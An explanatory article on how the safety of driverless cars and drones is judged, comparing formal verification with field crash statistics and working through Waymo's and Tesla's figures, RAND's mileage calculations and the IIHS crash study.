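# Confidence in autonomous vehicles and drones: the limits of formal verification and of field statistics

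## What confidence in a driverless vehicle or drone means

Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, and drones fly themselves on jobs that once needed a pilot. Because people share streets and airspace with these machines, the companies that build them and the agencies that regulate them have to say how safe the machines are and how they know. They rely on two main kinds of evidence. Operating records compare crashes and other failures with miles driven or hours flown. Mathematical proofs show that a model of the machine follows a stated rule. Both kinds of evidence rest on assumptions, and they are only as good as the match between those assumptions and actual conditions on the street or in the air.

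People often claim that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the vehicle, which Waymo calls rider-only miles. The company reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

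That percentage applies to one kind of harm. For crashes with any reported injury, Waymo gives a reduction of 82%. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found a 68% reduction in a broader class, crashes serious enough to report to the police. These figures are compatible because they cover different classes of crash. A passenger worried about ending up in hospital needs a different figure from an insurer that pays for vehicle damage.

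The conditions matter as much as the harm. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, not freeways, and the human benchmark, the crash rate of the human drivers used for comparison, varies greatly from place to place. Waymo's figures put the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would have a lower rate than human drivers in San Francisco but a higher rate than those in Phoenix.

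Waymo's average also mixes every version of the software that ran in almost six years, because its miles go back to September 2020. Outsiders may be unable to separate the versions. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes, but its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lets them request confidentiality for the version of the driving system and for whether the car was inside its intended operating conditions when it crashed.

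Tesla's claims show how much a safety comparison depends on the baseline. A letter from the Office of Senator Markey cites reports that the company's finance chief called a car using its "Full Self-Driving" software ten times safer than a human-driven one. Philip Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that Tesla acknowledges in its fine print that the "US average" in its comparison represents cars more than twelve years old. Newer cars tend to have better brakes and more crash-avoidance equipment, so some of the gap may come from the car rather than the software.

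### Rates, and how sure anyone can be of them

A failure rate is the expected number of events of a stated kind per mile or per hour. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarises the insurance institute's study, which found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million driverless miles, compared with 4.06 per million for human drivers.

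A count of crashes is much less informative than a crash rate. Waymo reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), but it also put more robotaxis on the road. The federal crash files cannot be used to determine whether the rate rose or fell, because companies need not submit their mileage and NHTSA does not adjust its counts for distance or operating conditions, according to the agency's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

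Even a proper rate depends partly on luck. Waymo's tables show a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta because the company recorded none there. But its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles in the city, and human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance at the benchmark rate. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would still have roughly a 15% chance of recording none. Luck does not plausibly explain the difference across all five of Waymo's areas combined, where the benchmark predicts about 58 serious-injury crashes and the company's percentages imply that it had about three.

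Statisticians express this kind of confidence with a confidence interval, a range produced by a method that captures the true rate at least, say, 95% of the time. The interval accounts only for chance, so if the benchmark is wrong, more miles will just make the wrong comparison look more precise. Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers' injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The company acknowledges that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on that estimate, that under-reporting may differ between cities, and that no perfect like-for-like comparison exists.

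### Assistance, automation and operating conditions

Self-driving cars and autonomous drones are cyber-physical systems, machines whose safety depends on both their software and the physical motion it controls. Correct code is therefore not enough to make them safe. For example, a braking routine whose calculations assume dry asphalt will stop the car too late on ice.

Who is responsible for watching the road depends on the level of automation. SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines the usual scale in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (all driving, everywhere). A Level 2 system is driver assistance. It can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human must stay fully engaged, which NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes as "you drive, you monitor". At Level 4 the system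 does all the driving within certain limits and no human has to stand ready to take over, which NHTSA summarizes as "you ride". NHTSA reserves the term automated driving system for Levels 3 to 5. Level 3 is awkward because the system drives but may call on the human to take back control.

An SAE level describes the feature in use at a given moment and the role its design gives the human, regardless of what the human does. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, but is neglecting the job.

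This distinction affects what mileage figures measure. Tesla advertises 5.3 million miles per crash for its software, but The Next Web notes that the figure describes supervised driving. It therefore measures the human and the machine together. Supervisors presumably prevent some crashes the machine would have had alone, and perhaps cause others by intervening badly or not at all, so nobody can work out the machine's own failure rate from this figure.

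An automated driving system also has an operational design domain: the roads, weather, speeds, hours and other conditions in which its designers intend it to operate. In October 2026 Tesla moved the closing time of its robotaxi service in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Elon Musk, its chief executive, said it could not yet run later because the company was still working on avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, the Los Angeles Times reported. Miles driven in daylight are weak evidence of how the system will perform in that extra hour. For a drone, the equivalent limits would include wind, altitude and the presence of other aircraft. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, find operational design domains useful for cars because roads are fairly orderly, and they want engineers to formalise the idea for machines that work elsewhere.

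### What a proof is about

A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. A model is a simplified mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, such as equations for how a car slows when it brakes. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that the model satisfies the specification. Engineers often prove things about a model because the complete machine is too complicated to reason about directly.

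Verification in the broad sense means checking, by proof, testing or simulation, whether a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means checking whether those requirements were the right ones and whether the system does what people need where they use it. A drone's software could provably keep the aircraft ten metres from every obstacle on its map, but if the map leaves out a power cable, the drone could hit the cable even though the proof is correct.

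Leahy and colleagues use the example of a rule that a car must stop at least ten feet away when it sees a pedestrian. To follow the rule, the car has to recognise a pedestrian in its sensor signals, decide to stop, and carry out the stop. Engineers may be able to verify any one of these steps, but to make a claim about the whole car they have to connect all three, and each step has its own kind of description. Because the rule applies only when the car sees a pedestrian, a car that never notices the pedestrian has not broken it.

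### Two traditions of evidence

The division between counting failures and proving their absence predates robotaxis. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) contrasted a "statistical" position with a "perfectionist" one. A fault is a defect in a program, and a failure is an occasion when the program behaves wrongly. A faulty program may run for years without failing if nothing triggers the defect.

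On the statistical view, assessors run the software under conditions like those of real use, count the failures, and estimate θ, the probability of failure on each demand (one occasion of use, such as a flight or a car trip). On the perfectionist view, assessors look to careful development, inspection, systematic testing and proof for grounds to believe that the program has no relevant faults, and they want to know the probability of perfection. "Perfect" can have a limited meaning, such as free of faults that could cause danger.

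Bertolino and Strigini connected the two by asking how likely the software is to get through T demands without a failure, a question that matters to both camps.

P(no failure in T) = P(perfect) + P(faulty) × P(no failure in T, if faulty)

Someone who assumes that all software has faults sets P(perfect) to zero. If the demands are independent, the probability of getting through T of them without a failure is then (1 − θ)ᵀ, which shrinks exponentially towards zero as T grows.

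| System and service life | Demands (T) | Chance of no failure if θ = 1 in 1,000 | If θ = 1 in 10 million | If θ = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear shutdown system, 30 years | 60 | 0.94 | 0.999994 | almost 1 |
| Flight-critical system, 400 airliners, 30 years | 3.6 million | about 0 | 0.698 | 0.9964 |
| Critical system in 1 million cars, 10 years | 3 billion | about 0 | about 0 | 0.05 |

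Even at one failure in a billion trips, the car system has only a 5% chance of a failure-free record. If assessors had good reason to put the probability that it has no faults at 90%, the chance of a failure-free record would be at least 90% for any number of trips. Over very long service, moderate confidence that a system has no faults therefore supports a higher chance of a failure-free record than an extremely low failure rate does.

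Good reason to believe that a program is perfect is hard to get. Bertolino and Strigini observed that many programs turn out to contain bugs after rigorous checking, and that almost nobody collects statistics on how often a given checking method misses them. They thought claims of perfection plausible mainly for very simple programs, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for one narrow type of failure that a proof excludes. Neither case covers the control software of a whole car. A 99% probability of perfection also leaves open how bad the software might be in the remaining 1% of cases. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a defect that was certain to lose the mission, and a single realistic test can expose a defect of that kind.

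Statistical evidence also has a weakness, because test conditions must resemble actual use and assessors struggle to judge whether they do. Bertolino and Strigini therefore wanted both kinds of evidence.

Their car example sets a harsher standard than most robotaxi companies claim to meet. It requires that there be no failures in the life of a model, whereas "safer than a human driver" permits crashes as long as there are fewer of them. Field statistics can support that weaker claim for fairly common harms, but deaths are rarer, so firm conclusions about them require far more mileage.

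### Why learned components make both harder

Driverless cars rely on neural networks to recognise what is around them. These networks learn their behaviour from data, so engineers have no programmer-written rules to check. Nor does anyone have a complete specification, in terms of camera pixels, of what counts as a cyclist. In *Assured Autonomy*, a report on expert workshops, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) judged that engineers might formally verify a vehicle's control module, but that verification of perception networks would have to be statistical. People also expect drivers to act reasonably, and Leahy and colleagues point out that what is plainly reasonable to a human is very hard to write as a set of requirements.

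Updates create a separate difficulty because a proof about one version of a network may not hold for the next, and a failure rate measured on earlier software may describe a version that is no longer on the road. A company can pool the miles driven by successive versions, but it then needs reason to believe that the newest is no worse than the rest. Restarting the count with each release would be stricter but would leave very few miles for any version. Topcu and colleagues proposed that engineers treat verification as provisional and keep re-checking its assumptions during operation. They also described a circular problem that no choice of method removes, which is that regulators want assurance before wide deployment, but complete assurance requires experience that only wide deployment can provide.

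### Trustworthy and trusted

A system is trustworthy for a given use if the evidence justifies relying on it, and trusted if people do rely on it. People may trust a system more or less than the evidence justifies. Topcu and colleagues warn that people may refuse to use an autonomous system, mistrust it or over-trust it. Over-trust is a particular danger at Level 2, where safety depends on a human who keeps watching. The Next Web reports that the European Transport Safety Council has raised this risk about Tesla's system.

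Distrust can be well informed. According to Electrek, a Reuters investigation in 2026 found that Tesla's data labellers, who help train its driving software, did not trust it to drive them. Their opinion deserves some weight because they work on the software's training, though it is no substitute for a failure rate. Public alarm can also follow an event that reveals little about the machine. A collision in San Francisco involving at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person and prompted safety concerns about driverless cars, although the Los Angeles Times notes that the Waymo was not responsible.

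## How many failure-free miles a safety claim needs

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet that was just as dangerous would have a better-than-even chance of covering its first 50 million miles without a death. A company can use a clean record as evidence of safety only if the record is long enough to make luck an unlikely explanation.

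### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a fleet has a failure rate of p per mile, that p is the same for every mile, and that what happens in one mile has no effect on any other. The formula that Bertolino and Strigini used for separate demands then applies to miles, and for a very small p it is almost exactly an exponential:

P(no failure in n miles) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

To claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below p, the fleet needs a clean record so long that a fleet with rate p would achieve it only one time in twenty. Setting e^(−pn) equal to 1/20 and solving for n gives

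n = ln(20) / p ≈ 3 / p

To rule out a given failure rate, the fleet therefore has to drive without failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that rate.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research organisation RAND, applied this rule to the 2013 death rate and got 275 million miles. The distance falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level they note the car industry sometimes uses for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%. The type of harm affects the distance even more. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so a fleet needs to drive only 3.9 million miles without one.

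The 95% is the chance that a fleet with rate p would fail the test. It is not the probability that a fleet that passes is safer than human drivers, which also depends on what there was reason to believe about the fleet beforehand. Fleets that are safer than human drivers can also fail. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate has only a 9% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with a fifth of the human rate has a 55% chance.

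A death does not end the exercise, but it lengthens it. If the fleet has had k deaths, the calculation uses the chance of k or fewer:

P(k or fewer) ≈ e^(−pn) × [1 + pn + (pn)²/2 + … + (pn)ᵏ/k!]

Setting this to 1/20 and solving for n gives the distances below, all for the 2013 death rate.

| Deaths so far | Value of pn needed | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
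| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

### Why finer questions take billions of miles

The zero-failure rule gives only an upper bound on the failure rate. Estimating the rate takes far more miles, because the precision of an estimate depends on the number of events. A count of x random events typically varies by about √x, so a 95% interval extends 1.96/√x of the estimate to each side. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% therefore requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

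Showing a modest improvement is about as hard. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the fleet about 43. That gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck at 95% confidence. Because the expected result falls exactly on the threshold, the test would detect the improvement only half the time. This probability of detecting a real improvement is called the test's power. Raising it to 80% takes 11 billion miles, with expected deaths of 124 and 99.

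RAND's results table gives the 11-billion figure, while its text gives both the 5-billion and 11-billion figures. The first three rows of the table here are RAND's, and its formulas reproduce all nine distances in them. The last row applies the calculation behind the 5-billion figure to the other two harms.

| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
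|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |
| A 20% improvement, with 50% power | 5 billion | 70 million | 28 million |

A test with low power is more likely to miss a real improvement. If it does, regulators may keep a safer car off the road, and people will go on dying in crashes that car would have avoided. Kalra and Paddock point out that answering a less demanding question would take fewer miles, such as whether the fleet is at most slightly worse than human drivers. If regulators would accept a death rate up to 20% above the human rate and the fleet's rate was in fact 20% below it, the gap to detect would double and the required distance would fall to a quarter, or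 about 2.8 billion miles.

### A fleet with 271.3 million miles

Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by the end of June 2026, close to RAND's 275 million. With no deaths, that total would have supported a claim of fewer than 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly above the target of 1.09. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week earlier in the year, so it could have driven the remaining 3.7 million in less than a week.

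People have died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars. In San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a Tesla reportedly travelling at about 98 miles per hour caused a multi-vehicle collision, according to the law firm DAM Firm's *Waymo Crash Data*. One person died. The Tesla hit an empty Waymo that had stopped legally, according to Humanoid Liability, a website on liability for robots. In Tempe, Arizona, on 14 September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that the company says was yielding to a pedestrian. Less than a second later another car hit the rider, who died, and its driver fled, Boing Boing (2025) reported.

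Two fatal crashes is a minimum, because Waymo does not publish a separate count of them. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, two in the San Francisco area and one in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe. Those three would include any fatal crashes, so the total should be two or three. The figures could still be missing a case, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it has the police report.

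These counts depend on what qualifies as involvement in a crash. Waymo counts any crash in which something touched its car in traffic, regardless of fault, and records the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. In Los Angeles in July 2026, after the period covered by the 271.3 million miles, a car hit a pedestrian and then swerved across the road into a Waymo. The company's federal report lists the pedestrian's serious injury, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*.

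The contact rule can also leave out crashes that a Waymo helped to cause. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that entered a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV trying to get round it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The truck's passengers survived, but if they had died, the comparison with human drivers would have left out their deaths because nothing touched the Waymo.

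With two deaths, Waymo's fleet would need 578 million miles to show that its death rate is below the 2013 rate, more than twice what it had driven. At 95% confidence, its 271.3 million miles show only that the rate is below 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, or below 2.9 if there were three deaths. Drivers at the 2013 rate would have had about three deaths over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had two or fewer about 43% of the time. These data give no sign that Waymo's cars are deadlier than human drivers, but they are not enough to establish that the cars are less deadly. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

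If both crashes are left out because other drivers appear to have caused them, a fair comparison must also leave out the crashes that human drivers were involved in but didn't cause, which would lower the benchmark. If human drivers were at fault in half of the fatal crashes they were involved in, the benchmark would halve and the zero-failure distance would double to 550 million miles, leaving Waymo still well short.

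### A national rate on city streets

The national death rate also counts deaths rather than fatal crashes. Driverless Future, a website that criticises the RAND study, argues that fatal crashes are the better measure because one crash may kill several people for reasons unrelated to the driver. There were 1.03 fatal crashes per 100 million miles in 2015, and using that rate raises the zero-failure distance to 291 million miles.

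A larger correction goes the other way. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, which makes one crash in 200 miles of driving. If only one of the cars belongs to the fleet, the fleet has one crash in 100 miles and looks twice as dangerous as average, even though it did as well as the other car. To avoid this error, Waymo compares its record with the number of human-driven vehicles in crashes, which averages 1.8 per police-reported crash. If fatal crashes also involved 1.8 vehicles on average, which they may not, the human benchmark would be about 1.85 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with two fatal crashes would then need 340 million miles, which is still more than Waymo has.

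The national figure includes rural roads, freeways, heavy trucks and motorcycles, while most robotaxis drive on city streets. Interstate highways carried about a quarter of American traffic in 2015 but had only about 12% of the fatal crashes, by Driverless Future's figures, so leaving them out would raise the benchmark. Leaving out motorcycles, whose death rate RAND put at about 23 per 100 million miles, would lower it. City traffic is also slower, which makes each crash less likely to kill. Some of these effects raise the benchmark and others lower it, and the national figure alone doesn't show which are stronger.

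As with injuries, the human benchmark for crashes causing serious injury or death varies between cities, from 0.10 per million miles in Phoenix to 0.39 in San Francisco, which is one reason Waymo advises against using a national average. Under the zero-failure rule, the miles required are inversely proportional to the benchmark. The same holds after two deaths, when Waymo would need 289 million miles if the right benchmark for its streets were twice the 2013 national rate, and almost 1.2 billion if it were half that rate.

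The national rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and since 2014 it has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a fleet with no deaths would need only 224 million miles. A safety standard based on this rate becomes easier to meet when human drivers get worse.

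Some critics reject the average human driver as the standard. Driverless Future argues that the average includes drunk, tired and texting drivers, and that no society would accept a machine that made errors at the same rate. Stricter targets require more miles. Starting from 0.71 failures per 100 million miles and applying a safety factor of two, *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates a requirement of 844 million failure-free miles.

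### The older limit

Software engineers faced a much harder version of this problem in aviation, where some safety-critical equipment on airliners had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation for a single system.

Butler and Finelli's 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a case ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the expected wait for one failure would be 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

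Butler and Finelli also considered whether fixing bugs could shorten the testing time. Reliability growth models, then popular, use the record of past repairs to predict the failure rate of the repaired program. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. They extended this trend and found that the program would meet the ten-hour requirement after 23 repairs, but that finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Across six programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Bugs found late rarely cause failures, so the time needed to find them cancels out the gain from fixing them.

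Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined the other grounds engineers offer for confidence, such as redundant components and good development practice. They argued that each runs into limits as the requirement gets stricter. Combining them supports stronger claims, but for some real systems those claims still fell short of the requirement, often by several orders of magnitude.

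Readers sometimes took this as a fixed ceiling, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looked back at the paper, Littlewood and Strigini denied having set one. The reliability anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence available and how much testing someone will pay for. Faster computers had by then made very long simulated tests feasible, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment was realistic and could recognise a wrong answer.

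Safety is easier to demonstrate statistically for cars than for airliners. At an average of 25 miles per hour, the 2013 road death rate was about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, some 270 times the airliner limit. Butler and Finelli reserved the term "ultrareliability" for rates below one in 10 million hours, and the rate for human driving is slightly too high to qualify. This is why a large robotaxi fleet might collect in years the kind of evidence that an aircraft test programme could not collect in centuries.

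### What the exponential takes for granted

The formula e^(−pn) is meant for miles that are independent and equally likely to produce a failure, and real miles are neither. Some of the resulting errors matter little, but others can invalidate the calculation.

The formula still works if the rate varies from mile to mile, provided the mix of miles stays the same, because it then uses the average rate. A change in the mix is a problem because it changes that average. For example, a fleet might have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on easy roads and 6 on hard ones. If it drives 90% of its miles on easy roads, its overall rate is 1.05, slightly below the 2013 human rate. If the company then expands until half the miles are on hard roads, the rate roughly triples to 3.25, even though the cars haven't changed.

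Waymo's mix of driving conditions is changing. It has begun driving on freeways and, according to Waymo (2026), has expanded to airports and more complex areas. Almost none of its existing miles were driven in snow. The company has also found that crash rates are generally higher late at night, but it cannot adjust the human benchmark for time of day because public mileage figures are annual averages.

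Independence matters because failures may come in clusters. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so a single fault can affect many of them on the same day. In the extreme case where deaths always came in groups of ten, a fleet with the 2013 death rate would average only 0.3 such groups in 275 million miles. Its chance of completing those miles without a death would be 74% instead of 5%, so a clean record would be almost no evidence of safety.

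The assumption that companies break most often, and deliberately, is that the software stays the same. Driverless Future criticizes RAND's method for relying on it. It argues that the failure rate should tend to fall with each failure, because when one car crashes, the developer can correct the software in every car. That is plausible for faults the developer finds and understands. But an update can also introduce a new fault, and then the old miles make the new version look safer than it is. Waymo's pooled record does give its recent software more weight, because the company drove more than a third of its total miles in the first half of 2026. Those 100 million miles alone, with no deaths, would support a claim of no more than 3 deaths per 100 million miles.

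Strigini accepts that the assumptions are usually wrong but still thinks the calculation is worth doing. On a mailing list for safety engineers, he argued that a claim is overoptimistic if it fails even when every mile counts as relevant evidence. On this view, 275 million miles is a minimum for anyone relying on mileage alone.

### How far fleets have overtaken RAND

Kalra and Paddock converted their distances into years by assuming 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, or 21.9 million miles a year. At that pace the 8.8 billion miles would take 400 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post in the same exchange, Jones (2025) called this figure "just silly" and asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years.

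The assumption was generous when RAND made it, since Google's test fleet then had 55 vehicles and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode in six years. But Waymo had reached 170.7 million rider-only miles by the end of 2025 and added about 100 million more in the next six months, around nine times the pace of RAND's hypothetical fleet. Its total now exceeds every distance in the table above for injuries and crashes, but none of the distances for deaths.

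Driverless Future would draw conclusions about deaths from those more frequent crashes. It argues that a car much better than human drivers at avoiding minor crashes is probably better at avoiding fatal ones too, and that a plausible reason for the opposite is hard to imagine. This is a sensible argument, and Waymo's large reductions in injuries make a high death rate less likely. But it relies on a link between minor and fatal crashes that nobody has measured for driverless cars. A car could be excellent in ordinary traffic and still fail badly in a rare situation that kills. At least two of Waymo's roughly three serious crashes appear to have been fatal, so its 95% reduction in all serious crashes, fatal and nonfatal together, does not show how much it has reduced deaths.

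Waymo also points out that large differences in safety take fewer miles to detect than small ones. RAND's estimate of billions of miles assumes an improvement of only 20%. For a fleet with one-fifth of the human death rate, an exact calculation gives 578 million miles. The safety claim would hold only if the fleet had no more than two deaths over that distance, and a fleet this safe would have an 87% chance of meeting that condition. RAND's formula is unreliable here because it assumes at least 30 events. For a 90% improvement it gives 70 million miles, less than even a fleet with no deaths would need. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 578 million around the end of 2027.

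The record so far does not show that the difference is that large. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles is a rate of 0.74 per 100 million, about a third below the 2013 figure, though chance could easily have doubled or halved it. If 0.74 were the true rate, confirming the improvement with 80% power would take about 3.7 billion miles by RAND's formula. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 16 years, or between three and four if the weekly mileage doubled every year, compared with the centuries RAND estimated.

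The growth in miles driven does not resolve the part of RAND's argument about approval before release, because Waymo collected its miles on public streets after regulators had let it operate there. A company about to launch its first driverless car has no such record. Littlewood and Strigini thought the authorities might reasonably set a less demanding requirement at first in such cases, but wanted them to treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk rather than stretch the technical evidence to justify it.

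## What companies' crash statistics show and omit

Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show how often they kill people, so the statistical case for their safety rests mainly on injuries, which are common enough to count. Waymo also has to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets. This is harder than counting its own crashes and miles, because nobody records human driving as closely as Waymo records its own.

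### How Waymo makes the comparison

Waymo starts with the crash reports it files under NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required them since 2021. It keeps the crashes in which the car had no human driver and something touched it in traffic. It leaves out cars parked in a proper space, because police databases don't count them as crashed vehicles either. It counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone reported being hurt, and as a serious-injury crash if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury. It then divides each count by the miles its cars drove without a human driver to get a rate.

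Waymo publishes each crash's federal report number and the categories it assigned, so outsiders can check how it classified the crashes. According to Waymo (2025), the company began counting injuries of unknown severity in October 2024, in a release it revised partly in response to two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse. It later found that one of its files still used the old definition and mislabelled eight crashes.

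Waymo calculates its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates in the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments, both of which raise the human crash rate.

One adjustment accounts for crashes not reported to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so dividing the police-recorded rate by 0.68 gives an estimate of the full rate, which is 47% higher. Waymo applies this correction only to the benchmark for all injury crashes. It uses uncorrected police counts for serious injuries and airbag deployments.

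The other adjustment accounts for where the fleet drives. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, so they average three. If robotaxis do three-quarters of their driving downtown, the fair benchmark for them is five. Waymo divides the map into cells of about half a square mile and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drove there. In data up to July 2024, this weighting raised the injury benchmark by 29% and the airbag benchmark by 18%.

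Without the weighting and the reporting correction, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would shrink to about 66%, assuming the weighting still has the effect it had in 2024. The weighting is easier to defend because robotaxi passengers cluster in dense districts, while the reporting correction applies one national estimate to every city.

The benchmark also has to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because the mileage total for human drivers includes the miles of every vehicle in a collision. In 2022 American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi fleet as safe as the average driver would have 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, and comparing that with 1.9 would make it look about three-quarters more dangerous. Counting injured people would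 avoid this problem, but the federal reports give only the worst injury in each crash, not the number of people hurt.

### Results through June 2026

The latest release, which Waymo (2026) announced on 24 September, covers 271.3 million rider-only miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
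| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

The serious-injury result depends on very few crashes. Waymo's 89.5% reduction in Phoenix is consistent with one crash, compared with between nine and ten expected from the benchmark. Its 93.9% reduction in San Francisco is consistent with two, compared with about 33 expected. The other three areas had none, so the total across all five areas is three crashes, compared with 58 expected.

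A count of three serious crashes could differ from the fleet's true average by luck. A fleet that averaged 8.8 over this distance would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and a fleet that averaged 0.6 would have three or more only 2.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, which is 85% to 99% below the human benchmark of 58. The human rate would fall inside the interval only if the benchmark were more than six times too high.

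The count of three serious crashes could still rise, because Waymo leaves a case out until it has the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%. Waymo reported a 92% reduction over 170 million miles and later a 94% reduction over 220 million. Both percentages are consistent with the same three crashes, so the improvement comes from adding miles without another serious crash.

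Waymo's advantage varies greatly with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 the benchmark predicts. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the predicted 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of those the benchmark predicts.

In most of these crashes, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the federal reports from all operators with a national sample of police-reported crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers were equal. Abrupt braking by driverless cars would also lower this ratio, because more drivers would hit them from behind, but Jang saw no sign of this in how the cars were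 moving at impact.

### A count by insurers' researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made its own comparison, published in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) excluded robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human drivers' count.

The researchers began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024. Many were duplicates, because companies file updates and sometimes two companies must report the same crash. Removing these left 977 incidents. About a quarter of those happened off public roads, happened while a human was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway. Excluding these and two more that had no usable description left 736 crashes.

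The researchers then read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. At least two of the three researchers had to agree. A simple damage threshold would have been unfair to robotaxis because a light knock can ruin a costly sensor. Towing would also be an unfair test. In the wider set of federal reports that Jang studied, which includes supervised cars, only the automated car was towed after 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle was towed after 159. Jang attributes the difference to operators collecting any car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it has little damage.

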